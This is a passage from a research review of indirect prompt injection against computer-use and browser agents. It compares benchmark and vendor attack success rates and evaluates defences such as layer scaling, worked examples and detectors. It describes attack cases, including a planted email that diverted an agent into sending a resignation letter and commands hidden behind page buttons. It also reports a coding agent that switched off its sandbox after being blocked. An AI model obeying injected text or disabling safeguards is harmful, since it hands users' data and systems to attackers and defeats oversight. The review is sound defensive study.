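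The effect of the fourth condition is clear when the attacks are grouped by type of harm. Deleting an important file can take a single command, and GPT-4o completed more than 90% of the attacks that tampered with files or data in this way. Stealing a file takes longer, because the agent has to read it, copy the contents and send them somewhere. No agent completed such a theft through the forum or the file-sharing site, although GPT-4o attempted 88% of the thefts on the forum and 73% on the file-sharing site. Through the chat program, where sending data is easy, GPT-4o attempted every theft and completed 30%.

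The two rows for Operator, OpenAI's agent, measure the fifth condition. Operator asks for confirmation before critical actions and pauses when it suspects an injection. The lower figure applies if the user refuses whenever the agent asks during the attack, and the higher one applies if the user always agrees. Real users probably fall between the two, since the supervisors in Tang and colleagues' study of dark patterns did worst on the designs where Operator had stopped to ask.

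Attack success also depends on how much the user delegates. Attacks on the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 47.5% of tests when requests were vague and 38.5% when they were detailed. None succeeded when the user asked Claude only to find the instructions, not to carry them out. GPT-4o still completed 37.0% of attacks with the same kind of request.

### Starting from the user's request

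Liao and colleagues also ran 50 tests from the beginning, so that the agent had to find the page by itself. They chose the 50 on which attacks had succeeded most often, so the results describe a bad case rather than a typical one. The version of the paper from March 2026 extends this experiment to Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers read the logs by hand and sorted the outcomes:

| Agent | Never reached the hostile text | Ignored or detected it | Stopped abruptly | Tried and failed | Completed the attack |
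|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, user approves everything | 11 | 16 | 0 | 2 | 21 of 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 25 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 24 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 30 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 38 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 of 50 |

With its checks enabled, Operator completed five of the 50 attacks, and the checks stopped 33. The published outcomes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 add up to 47 of the 50 tests, so its row is less certain than the others. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 83% is based on 46 tests and would be 76% if the other four had all failed.

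Whenever an attack on Operator or Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in these runs, the agent also finished the user's own task, so a user might not notice that anything had gone wrong.

### Does weak ability protect agents?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 each completed half of the attacks, but the other half failed for different reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't find the page in 15 tests, and in seven it tried the attacker's task but got it wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 always found the page and completed every attack it attempted. It avoided harm only in the 25 tests where it recognised the injection.

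The counts allow the two effects to be separated for four of the Claude models:

| Model | Attempted, of those that reached the text | Completed, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 of 35 (91%) | 25 of 32 (78%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30 of 39 (77%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39 of 44 (89%) | 38 of 39 (97%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |

Weak ability protected the earlier models on these tasks, but that protection had almost gone by Claude Opus 4.5. Attempts showed no such trend and fell sharply with Claude Opus 4.6, which is more capable than its predecessor, so greater skill does not by itself make a model more likely to obey an attacker. Saban's retest of VPI-Bench pop-ups also suggests this, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 almost always resisted them.

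A weak agent can still complete an attack. In the main RedTeamCUA experiment, GPT-4o finished the user's task in 80.0% of tests, compared with 98.2% for the general version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet it completed far more attacks. It was capable enough to run a single destructive command. By contrast, Cao and colleagues found that the small model UI-TARS attempted 79% of the attacks on Amazon and 70% of those on Messenger but completed none. In one run it wrote that it would look for the user's bank details in some notes, but it kept opening messages and never did.

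Studies of agents that call software tools instead of clicking have mixed results on whether more capable models are more vulnerable. In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), which hides attacks in tool descriptions, the five most capable models carried out the harmful action in over 89% of cases, while Qwen3 32B sometimes failed to complete it because it couldn't follow the steps. *ToolHazard* (2026) gives a similar explanation for the small Qwen3-4B's lower rate. But in *INFUSE* (2026), attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, the newer GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports no consistent relationship between ability and vulnerability across nine agents doing financial tasks.

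These results are compatible if ability mainly affects whether an agent can finish the attacker's task and training mainly affects whether it starts. A new model usually changes in both, so its overall rate can rise or fall. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyses a public attack competition, likewise concludes that robustness depends more on a model's family and training than on its capability.

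Attack success rates also depend heavily on which attacks are counted. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model in the competition, where 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against it succeeded, but it completed 83% of the attacks in the 50-test experiment. The competition's figure includes every attempt by contestants, good or bad, whereas Liao and colleagues had kept only the attacks that worked best on earlier agents.

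Tests suggest that newer models are less vulnerable to familiar attacks, but the problem remains. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested tool-calling agents on AgentDojo, a widely used set of injection tests. Attacks with a fixed goal succeeded in 0.7% of cases against Claude Opus 5 and 0.8% against GPT-5.6 Sol. When the attacker aimed for a wrong result close to what the user had requested, the rates rose to 3.4% and 13.7%, and to 7.5% and 32.4% with three attempts. Similarly, the agent in the email experiment complied far more often when the attacker's task resembled the user's.

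*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller. Injected instructions succeeded in 81.8% to 90.9% of trials across all five model settings, a difference that a single trial in 11 would produce. The share of all trials that ended in an unsafe state rose from 72.2% at low reasoning effort to 94.3% at high effort, but that total includes openly harmful requests from the user, so the rise is not clear evidence that ability makes injection more dangerous. Neither study involves a screen, so they cannot show how often a current computer-use agent would complete an attack it read on one.

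### The benchmarks side by side

| Benchmark | What the attacker controls | What counts as success | Agents | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI-Bench, computer use | A pop-up, message or email | Two of three judging models agree that the agent finished the task | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0–51%, depending on platform |
| VPI-Bench, browser use | A pop-up, message or email | The same vote | Six models, including GPT-5 | 17–100%, depending on platform |
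| WASP | Posts, issues and comments | A program finds the intended change on the website | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0–17% |
| RedTeamCUA, starting at the hostile text | Comments, chat messages and shared files | A program finds the harm after at least one of three runs | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Operator | 8–66% |
| RedTeamCUA, 50 high-risk tests from the beginning | Comments, chat messages and shared files | The agent completes the harmful task | Operator and Claude models up to Opus 4.6 | 10–83% |

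Comparisons between agents are sound within each of the last two rows, and within each of the first two when the platform is the same. In WASP, however, the agents also differ in how they read the page. No two rows share the same tests and scoring, so a difference between rows, or between a row and a vendor's own figure, is weak evidence of which agent is safer.

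## What vendors and outside testers report about deployed agents

Companies that sell computer-use agents also test how often the agents follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in something they read. These tests often use newer models than the academic benchmarks cover. They don't count clicks diverted by decoy icons, transparent overlays or screens that change after the screenshot, so an agent with a rate of zero could still be vulnerable to those attacks.

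### Claude in the browser and on the desktop

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports two tests. In the browser test, Claude worked in 110 environments that contained attacks in screenshots or page text. Professional red-teamers supplied the attacks, which Anthropic tried first on the older Claude Opus 4.7 and then on newer models. Each environment allowed ten attempts, and Anthropic chose environments in which the agent always encountered the attack.

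The computer-use test used Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan, in 14 scenarios. Shade refines its attacks based on how models respond. It had up to 200 attempts per scenario, and Gray Swan had optimised it on the same scenarios.

The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. All models reasoned before acting.

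| Model | Browser, no injection safeguards | Browser, auto mode | Computer use, no injection safeguards | Computer use, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64 (10 of 110) | 0 | 0.07 (2 of 14) | 0.07 (2 of 14) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09 (7 of 110) | 0 | 0.18 (1 of 14) | 0.18 (1 of 14) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28 (2 of 110) | 0 | 2.25 (4 of 14) | 1.46 (4 of 14) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04 (18 of 110) | 0.09 (1 of 110) | 2.50 (6 of 14) | 1.93 (5 of 14) |

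Probes scan what the agent reads and flag likely injections. Auto mode combines them with a classifier that can block an action before it runs. Anthropic's browser products always run the probes, so the rates without safeguards describe the model alone, not a product customers would use.

The 0% attack success rate against auto mode is weaker evidence than 1,100 independent tests would be, because the attempts covered only 110 environments, with ten related attempts in each. With no successes in 110 environments, the true share of vulnerable environments could still be as high as 2.7% at 95% confidence. The attacks were also developed against an older model, so the test doesn't show how auto mode would do against attackers who adapted to it.

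On the desktop, the probes made no difference for the two most robust models. Reasoning seems to have mattered more, since attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.18% of attempts with reasoning and 3.57% without it.

When a classifier suspects a dangerous request about hacking or biology, Anthropic's system passes it to an older model than the one the customer selected. In the browser test, Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts on Fable 5.1, and those attempts produced 20 of the 29 successful attacks. That implies attacks succeeded about 17% of the time when Opus 4.8 took over and 0.9% of the time when Fable 5.1 answered alone. Opus 4.8 may have received the harder cases, so the difference doesn't measure the two models' robustness exactly.

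Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. Anthropic has since released another model, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### When the attacks improve too

The best evidence of progress comes from running old and new models against the same attacks. In *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, a post about its browser extension, Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5, both without extra safeguards. These rates exclude attacks the agent never encountered. Opus 5 ran at a lower reasoning setting than in the September test, which may be why its rate here is higher than the 2.09% in the table.

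The same post shows that a safeguard's measured benefit can largely disappear within a short time. In November 2025, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment against Opus 4.5, and improved safeguards cut the attacker's success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. Against the newer attacks, the strongest safeguards from that month cut it only from 17.6% to 16.7%. The two tests used different reasoning settings and grading methods, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the change.

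Anthropic retired its first browser test because the attacks in it no longer succeeded against its newest models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5's system card gave an attack success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios. On the newer attacks, the success rate without safeguards was above zero again.

A stronger attacker made a much larger difference in Anthropic's coding tests, which do not involve a graphical interface. Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts on Opus 5. A version that Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks succeeded in 90.93%, or 18.21% when probes were used. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong because Gray Swan optimised it on the same scenarios used in the test. The result is still a reason for caution about the low desktop rates, because the card reports no desktop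 test of the stronger version.

### Why one success in a hundred can be enough

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts therefore succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the other 99. The average rate is again 1%, but 100 attempts in a randomly chosen scenario have only a 1% chance of success, because repeating the attack doesn't help. An attacker who tried each scenario once would be certain to succeed in one of them.

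Published results fall between these extremes. The table compares them with the results expected if attempts were independent. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat. The last row treats the ten attempts in each of Anthropic's browser environments as one series.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | At least one success | If independent |
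|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's test | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's test | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Fable 5.1, browser | 2.64% | 10 | 9.1% | 23% |

Treating attempts as independent is a fair approximation for Opus 4.5 when there are few of them, but it overstates the risk as attempts increase, because the attacker has already succeeded in the easy scenarios and keeps failing in the hard ones. Fable 5.1's 29 failures all occurred in ten environments. If the failure rate were the same in every environment, they would have been spread over about 26.

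Assuming that attempts are independent can also understate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure may do better on later attempts, as MobileProbe did when it rewrote its dialogs. But repeated attempts also give a vendor more chances to notice the attack.

An attacker can also send one message to many people. If an email has a 1% chance of working on each of 1,000 agents, the expected number of victims is ten, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But the same email will tend to work or fail together on copies of the same model, so the actual number may be close to zero or far above ten.

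### Comparing vendors

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark compares models from different companies. The version in the Fable 5.1 card has 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical computer use. Its 1,804 attacks come from public competitions and do not adapt to the model under test. The probability that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts was 1.0% against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most other companies' models were between 24% and 53%.

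Fable 5.1 was weaker in graphical computer use than it was overall. Its rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% in graphical computer use, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero in tool use.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives attack success rates from an earlier version of the benchmark, published in July. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5's rate had more than doubled by September, after the reported set gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

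Comparisons between companies are less exact than comparisons between Claude models. Gray Swan tested Claude without safeguards aimed specifically at injection, but Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through public services that may include extra protection. This difference should favour the other companies, so it cannot explain Claude's lead.

### How OpenAI and Google test and protect their browser agents

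OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has an agent mode in which the model clicks and types for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in this agent, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. ITPro quotes the company as saying that it then trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently work.

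eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an internal demonstration in which the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI responded with an update that, according to TechInformed, included a newly trained model and tighter safeguards. The company still considers injection, like online scams, "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The demonstration shows that a serious attack was possible before the update, but not how often one would have succeeded.

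Google calls indirect prompt injection the primary new threat to browsers with agents, and says it can come from hostile sites, third-party content embedded in a page or user reviews. Chrome uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, to check each proposed action against the user's goal. Google Cloud says the critic receives only metadata about the action and can veto it. This keeps hostile page text away from the critic, but may also make it less able to detect when a button does something other than what it appears to do.

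According to The Hacker News (2025), Google also offers outsiders up to $20,000 for breaches such as making the agent take a rogue action without confirmation or extract sensitive data before the user has a real chance to refuse.

### Demonstrations on commercial products

Outside researchers usually test the whole product, including the browser around the model. A demonstration shows that an attack can work, but rarely shows how often it succeeds.

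Some of the first demonstrations followed Atlas's launch in October 2025. Tech Digest reports that researchers quickly found that instructions hidden in documents, such as Google Docs, could work against it. Fortune (2025) describes a user's demonstration that instead put hidden "copy to clipboard" actions behind buttons. An agent that presses such a button can overwrite the user's clipboard without obeying any hostile text, so training it to ignore instructions on the page would not necessarily help. OpenAI responded to Fortune by pointing to earlier comments by its security chief, who had described systems for quickly detecting and blocking attack campaigns.

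Under the same-origin policy, a browser stops one website from reading another's data, but an agent that can read all of a user's open sites is exempt. University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with agents in early 2026. In four of them, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026), an injection on one page could make the agent read data from another site. The browser still stops the hostile page from reading that data directly, but the agent can fetch it for the page.

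More demonstrations followed through the summer. The security company LayerX got several browsers, including Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, to bypass their guardrails and leak credentials (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). In July, four research teams broke AI agents within ten days, and Claude's Chrome extension was among the targets (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an attack on agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude's extension. That attack requires a malicious browser extension, which puts the attacker in a much stronger position than an advertiser.

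The most detailed account of vendors' reactions is Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), which reports tests by the company Forever Security on browsers built into five coding assistants. The test on Cursor, a code editor, most resembles the graphical-interface attacks described earlier. A web page showed the developer a harmless button labelled "Start setup" and hid a command for the agent behind it. The agent read the command and asked permission to run it, which the developer could grant by pressing Enter once. When Cursor's sandbox, which restricts what programs can do, blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again.

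In the test, the command only opened the Calculator, but an attacker could have launched any program with the developer's privileges. The attack depends on the model and doesn't work every time. Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October, three weeks after Forever reported it, but never replied to the researchers.

GitHub Copilot's browser let pages choose the address it displayed, so a hostile page could appear to be GitHub's login page. GitHub has fixed this too.

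In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a malicious project file could read other files on the computer once the developer clicked a link to it. The attack exploited a flaw in the browser's file protection and did not require the agent to misread the screen. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because developers must first choose to trust a project folder, though Anthropic accepted a report that another company, Noma Security, filed a day after Forever's. OpenAI had not replied about Codex. As of 29 October, Codex and VS Code still had no fix.

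### A reported attack on an actual user

Forever Security also claims to have found an attack on a customer's computer, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. A file in the Downloads folder looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions for the agent to install malware and send the attacker session tokens, which keep a user logged in to a service. Forever says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage and later reproduced the attack with Codex and Claude Code.

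The file was named AGENTS.md, which coding agents treat as a source of instructions, so the attacker did not need a deceptive button or a hidden layer. Forever suspects the file came from a compromised website but couldn't establish how it reached the computer. The case is evidence that criminals have begun to target agents, but not that they have manipulated a graphical interface to do so.

In the release post for its Chrome extension, Anthropic lists "real-world monitoring" among the sources of the attacks it trains Claude to resist, which is another hint that real attacks have occurred. The company doesn't describe the attacks it found this way or say whether they harmed a user. Other successful attacks may have gone unnoticed.

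### Confirmation prompts, restricted sites and supervised modes

Vendors also limit what a deceived agent can do. Some of these limits depend on the user noticing a problem, while others apply whether or not the user or the model detects one.

According to Particle.news' *Google Details Layered Chrome Safeguards for Gemini’s Agentic Browsing*, Google's agent pauses before sensitive steps such as visiting banking and medical sites, signing in with the password manager, making purchases and sending messages. The model cannot read stored passwords directly. Chrome also restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task, some of which it can read but not act on. This could limit the damage from an injection that tries to carry data from one site to another.

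Atlas offers a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's accounts, and Watch Mode, which is meant to keep the user aware and in control on sensitive sites. Logged-out mode would have prevented the resignation letter, because the agent could not have read the user's inbox or sent email from the user's account. But it would also have prevented the agent from setting up the out-of-office reply.

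Claude's extension now asks users for permission less often than it did. MoneyOval reports that the early version asked before publishing, making purchases or sharing sensitive data, and blocked categories such as financial services by default. In the general release, a classifier approves actions it rates as safe and blocks those that don't match the request. Users can switch back to manual approval, and company administrators can limit the extension to approved sites. Approved sites can still display hostile content, such as a stranger's message in webmail or a customer review in an online shop.

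The evidence on confirmation prompts is mixed. Liao and colleagues' tests of Operator showed that the benefit depends heavily on whether the user refuses when asked. In Tang and colleagues' study, supervisors were least reliable on the designs where the agent had stopped to ask.

Gal Weizman, a researcher at Forever, argues that developers routinely accept the prompt to trust a project because the coding assistant is unusable otherwise. He says "that prompt provides zero protection to the user." He did not measure how often people accept it, and he has an interest in the argument because two vendors had cited the prompt when they rejected his company's findings. The Cursor demonstration supports the narrower point that a developer who had seen a harmless button and then received a request to run a command could approve it with a single keypress.

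Automatic approval avoids this fatigue, but it also removes a person who might have noticed something wrong. Anthropic compared auto mode with an unprotected model, not with a user who reviews each action. Its tests show that the classifier and probes stop known attacks, but not whether the extension is safer in auto mode than with an attentive user.

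## Defences that filter the screen or train the model

Some defences try to make the agent harder to divert without changing its loop. They adjust the model's weights, add examples to its prompt, train it on hostile screens or have another program inspect the page first. Most assume that hostile content can be recognised by its appearance or wording.

### Strengthening a model's middle layers

A vision-language model passes its input through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention part selects which pieces of the input to draw on, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, transforms the result. In *LaSM*, Yan, Gui and colleagues (2025) studied how pop-ups affect attention in Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model with 28 layers. They measured how strongly each layer attended to two small patches of the screenshot, around the pop-up's close icon and its confirm button. They then compared cases where the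 model closed the pop-up with cases where it chose something else.

Attention looked nearly the same up to layer 21 whether the model was about to answer correctly or incorrectly, then diverged between layers 21 and 26, most clearly around the close icon. Yan and colleagues first strengthened those layers, but this made the model worse at closing pop-ups. They then tried strengthening all 28 layers and narrowed the range from each end in turn. Layers 7 to 18 worked best. Strengthening these also increased the later layers' attention to the close icon, so the late divergence may result from an error that begins earlier.

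LaSM multiplies the weights in the chosen layers by a factor α, which is 1.1 for this model. The paper writes the change to a layer with input X as

X′ = X + α · Attention(Norm(X))

X_next = X′ + α · MLP(Norm(X′)),

where Norm rescales the values. The method actually multiplies every weight matrix in both parts, so the effects compound. With α at 1.1, the attention part's output grows by roughly 21%, because two of the enlarged matrices act on it in sequence.

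The defence needs to scale the attention and feed-forward parts together. On the pop-up screens from Ma and colleagues' study, the model closed 8.05% of pop-ups without a defence and 84.80% with both parts scaled. Scaling only attention lowered the rate to 0.95%, and scaling only the feed-forward part lowered it to 0.47%. Yan and colleagues suggest that changing one part alone disrupts the flow of information between them, but they did not test that explanation. The 84.80% is the highest result from the search used to select the layers, so it probably overstates how well the method works.

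The factor α needs careful tuning. According to the supplement to *LaSM*, Qwen2-VL-7B closed 29.4% of pop-ups with α at 1.05, 94.8% at 1.10 and 16.1% at 1.30. Each model needs its own factor and range of layers. LaSM also requires access to the weights, so developers who use a closed model through an API cannot apply it.

### Where the 95% comes from

For their main test, Yan and colleagues put 12 styles of pop-up on 200 screenshots to make 2,400 altered screens. The styles combined three sizes, black or red text, and wording that either ignored the user's request or matched it. The model succeeded only if it chose the close icon. Clicking a legitimate button behind the pop-up counted as a failure.

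The paper's introduction claims a defence success rate above 95% for every style. Its results support this for only one combination, which is Qwen2-VL-7B with LaSM and an extra line in the prompt telling the model to close the page if nothing on it is useful. The average rates, in per cent, were:

| Defence | Qwen2-VL-7B, unrelated wording | Qwen2-VL-7B, matching wording | LLaVA-v1.6-13B, unrelated wording | LLaVA-v1.6-13B, matching wording |
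|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 14.8 | 68.6 | 60.8 |
| LaSM | 66.4 | 68.3 | 81.2 | 78.0 |
| Extra line in the prompt | 96.3 | 92.7 | 84.7 | 75.2 |
| LaSM and extra line | 100.0 | 99.8 | 86.9 | 90.3 |
| Preference training | 15.9 | 10.5 | 52.3 | 44.9 |

On Qwen, one sentence in the prompt worked much better than LaSM. The test favours both defences, because every screen contains a pop-up and closing it is always the right answer. The prompt also gives the close icon as its first example of an answer, so any change that made the model more likely to repeat that example would score well. When α was set too high, Qwen named the close icon over and over.

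### Whole tasks and clean screens

In a more demanding test on phone tasks, described in the supplement, Yan and colleagues used OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, a model trained to operate interfaces. They selected 224 tasks that the model had completed without error and inserted a pop-up at one random step of each. After the pop-up, the model saw the clean screen again and had to continue. It finished 18.75% of tasks without a defence, 24.55% with a warning to ignore pop-ups and 30.36% with LaSM. With both defences it finished 26.34%, so adding the warning made LaSM less effective in this test.

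LaSM raised the task completion rate from 18.75% to 30.36%, a relative improvement of 62%, but the protected agent still failed more than two-thirds of the tasks. It closed the pop-up in 94 tasks and finished 68, while the unprotected agent closed it in 44 and finished 42. LaSM therefore helped the agent get past the pop-up but then caused mistakes elsewhere.

The paper calls the loss of accuracy on ordinary screens negligible because the share of correct steps fell only from 80.02% to 78.70%. Those figures combine clean and attacked screens, so gains on attacked screens partly offset losses on clean ones. With the attacked screens excluded, the share fell from nearly 100% to about 91%. Part of this fall is due to task selection, because the unmodified model had completed every task and any change could only lower its score. Even so, an error on one clean step in eleven is a large loss for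 an agent that rarely meets a hostile pop-up.

Two situations caused many of the remaining failures. On a nearly blank screen, the model tended to obey the pop-up because there was little else to look at. When the pop-up appeared while the model was entering text, it almost always kept typing.

Yan and colleagues also acknowledge in the supplement that some pop-ups are legitimate, such as login and save dialogs, and that an attacker can copy their appearance and timing. LaSM is not designed to tell real dialogs from copies. Yan and colleagues did not report a test against an attacker who knew of the defence. They fixed the pop-ups' wording in advance, whereas a real attacker could download the same open model, scale its layers as LaSM does and revise the text until the attack worked.

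### Worked examples in the prompt

*In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025) describes a defence that needs no access to weights. It puts a few worked examples into the conversation before the agent starts work. Each contains a screenshot, a task and a model answer. In the hostile examples, the answer first lists suspicious or distracting elements to ignore, then plans and names the next action. In the harmless examples, the answer says that nothing looks unusual, so that the agent does not become suspicious of everything.

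Yang, Ci and Shou tested this on GPT-4o with the pop-ups from Zhang and colleagues' study. The examples reduced the attack success rate from 58.3% to 5.1%, while a plain instruction to ignore pop-ups reduced it only to 53.8%. Results for Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 were similar. Without an attack, the agent's task success rose from 40.3% to 45.8%, a difference of about four tasks out of 72.

Agents clicked fewer pop-ups when they looked for risks before planning. In a version with three pop-up examples, they clicked at 0.3% of opportunities, compared with 5.7% when they planned first. In one failure, the agent chose to click the pop-up, then noted that it was atypical and justified the click anyway. However, planning first gave a slightly higher task success rate under attack, 49.2% compared with 44.4%.

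Examples that looked different from the real attack still helped. When Yang, Ci and Shou changed the visual style of the examples and the trick in them, the attack success rate was 6.4%. This suggests that the agents learned something more general than the appearance of one pop-up, although the attacks stayed the same. The study did not test an attacker who revises the pop-up after seeing the defence, and its models date from 2024.

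The examples also cut the success rate of attacks using hidden form fields from about 42% to between 3.5% and 17.0%, depending on the variant. In these attacks, the page contains an extra field that resembles the real one, and the agent picks from a text list that includes both. Yang, Ci and Shou concede that nothing in the list shows which field is genuine. They therefore count refusing both as a successful defence, although it leaves the form empty, because it keeps the user's data safe.

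### Training the agent on hostile screens

In the last row of the LaSM comparison, training made the agents easier to divert. Yan and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and it lowered the defence success rate for both models and both kinds of wording. They argue that the training taught the models to pursue the user's task more strongly, which made them more likely to be diverted by a pop-up that mentioned the task.

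That result is a warning about only one training recipe. Saban attributed Claude Sonnet 4.6's resistance to pop-ups to its training, and both Anthropic and OpenAI train their agents on attacks. But the companies' published tests compare different models or add safeguards to a single model, so they do not isolate the effect of training.

Training on examples of one attack can also produce a defence that works only against that attack. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a simple text classifier, separate from any agent, on hostile forum posts and code issues. It caught 90% of new examples of the same kind but none from any other attack they tried.

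### Detectors that read the page first

A detector inspects the page or screenshot and can block it before the agent reads it. *WAInjectBench* compares 12 detectors on attacks against web agents. The text detectors caught only 1.4% of pop-ups, even when Liu, Wang and colleagues counted a flag from any one of them. The other words in a pop-up apparently obscured its instruction. GPT-4o identified 75% of screenshots with pop-ups and flagged 0.3% of harmless ones.

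Combining all the image detectors raised the share of pop-ups detected to 85%, but together they also flagged 16.8% of harmless screenshots. False alarms also accumulate when a detector checks a page piece by piece. The combined text detectors flagged 2.5% of harmless comments, which would block about 15% of pages with six or seven comments each.

Speed is another constraint, because the agent has to wait for the detector. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, avoid running a large model on every screenshot. Their program measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across the image:

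φ(x) = mean(‖∇x‖²) − (mean ‖∇x‖)²

Here ∇x is the change in brightness at each pixel. Du and colleagues expect hostile content to make a page unusually smooth, so they treat a low φ as suspicious. The program also inverts near-white areas to bring out faint text, extracts the words and searches them for commands and invitations to click. It took 1.81 seconds per screenshot, compared with 14.50 for GPT-4o. Both made many errors, with F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.75 for the program and 0.71 for GPT-4o.

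In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide newer results and a much larger test. They collected hostile text that a deployed browser agent encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026, and rewrote the surrounding pages to protect privacy. Every hostile page has a clean version that differs only in the injected text, so a detector cannot score well by learning which topics or layouts attackers favour.

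They used the pairs to train two small detectors called BrowseSafe-Guard, one for text and one for screenshots. The training rewards a detector for classifying each page correctly and for giving the hostile page a higher score than its twin. The table shows results for some of the detectors, with the hit rates calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates:

| Detector | Input | Hostile pages flagged | Clean pages flagged |
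|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | HTML | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | HTML | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | HTML | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | HTML | about 80% | 4.0% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Screenshot | 93% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Screenshot | 83% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Screenshot | 25% | 6.7% |

The small detectors had an advantage because they were trained on pages from the same collection as the test pages. Half the test pages were hostile, a far higher share than in ordinary browsing. If one page in 1,000 were hostile, the screenshot detector would block about 65 clean pages for every attack it caught. A stricter setting lowered the false alarm rate for text to around 1% but missed more attacks.

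Chen, Zhang and colleagues also built the collection in a way that favours detection. Three large models voted twice on each candidate page, and a page entered the benchmark only if at least four of the six votes found an injection. The benchmark therefore leaves out hostile text that these models generally fail to recognise, so the hit rates are weak evidence of how often a detector would catch such text.

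### Recognising an attack and following it anyway

A model can flag an injection as an attack and still follow it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave 15 models the same pages twice, once to classify and once to use in a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had also flagged the page as an attack when classifying it. Claude Opus 5.5 both flagged and followed the injection on 15.8% of pages, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 1.6%.

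These rates overstate the harm because they include partial compliance, even cases where the agent only adopted a tone or format that the injection requested. They still help explain why worked examples can succeed where a warning fails. The examples make the agent look for the attack before it plans, so it uses an ability that it may not otherwise use during the task.

### Attackers who revise their text

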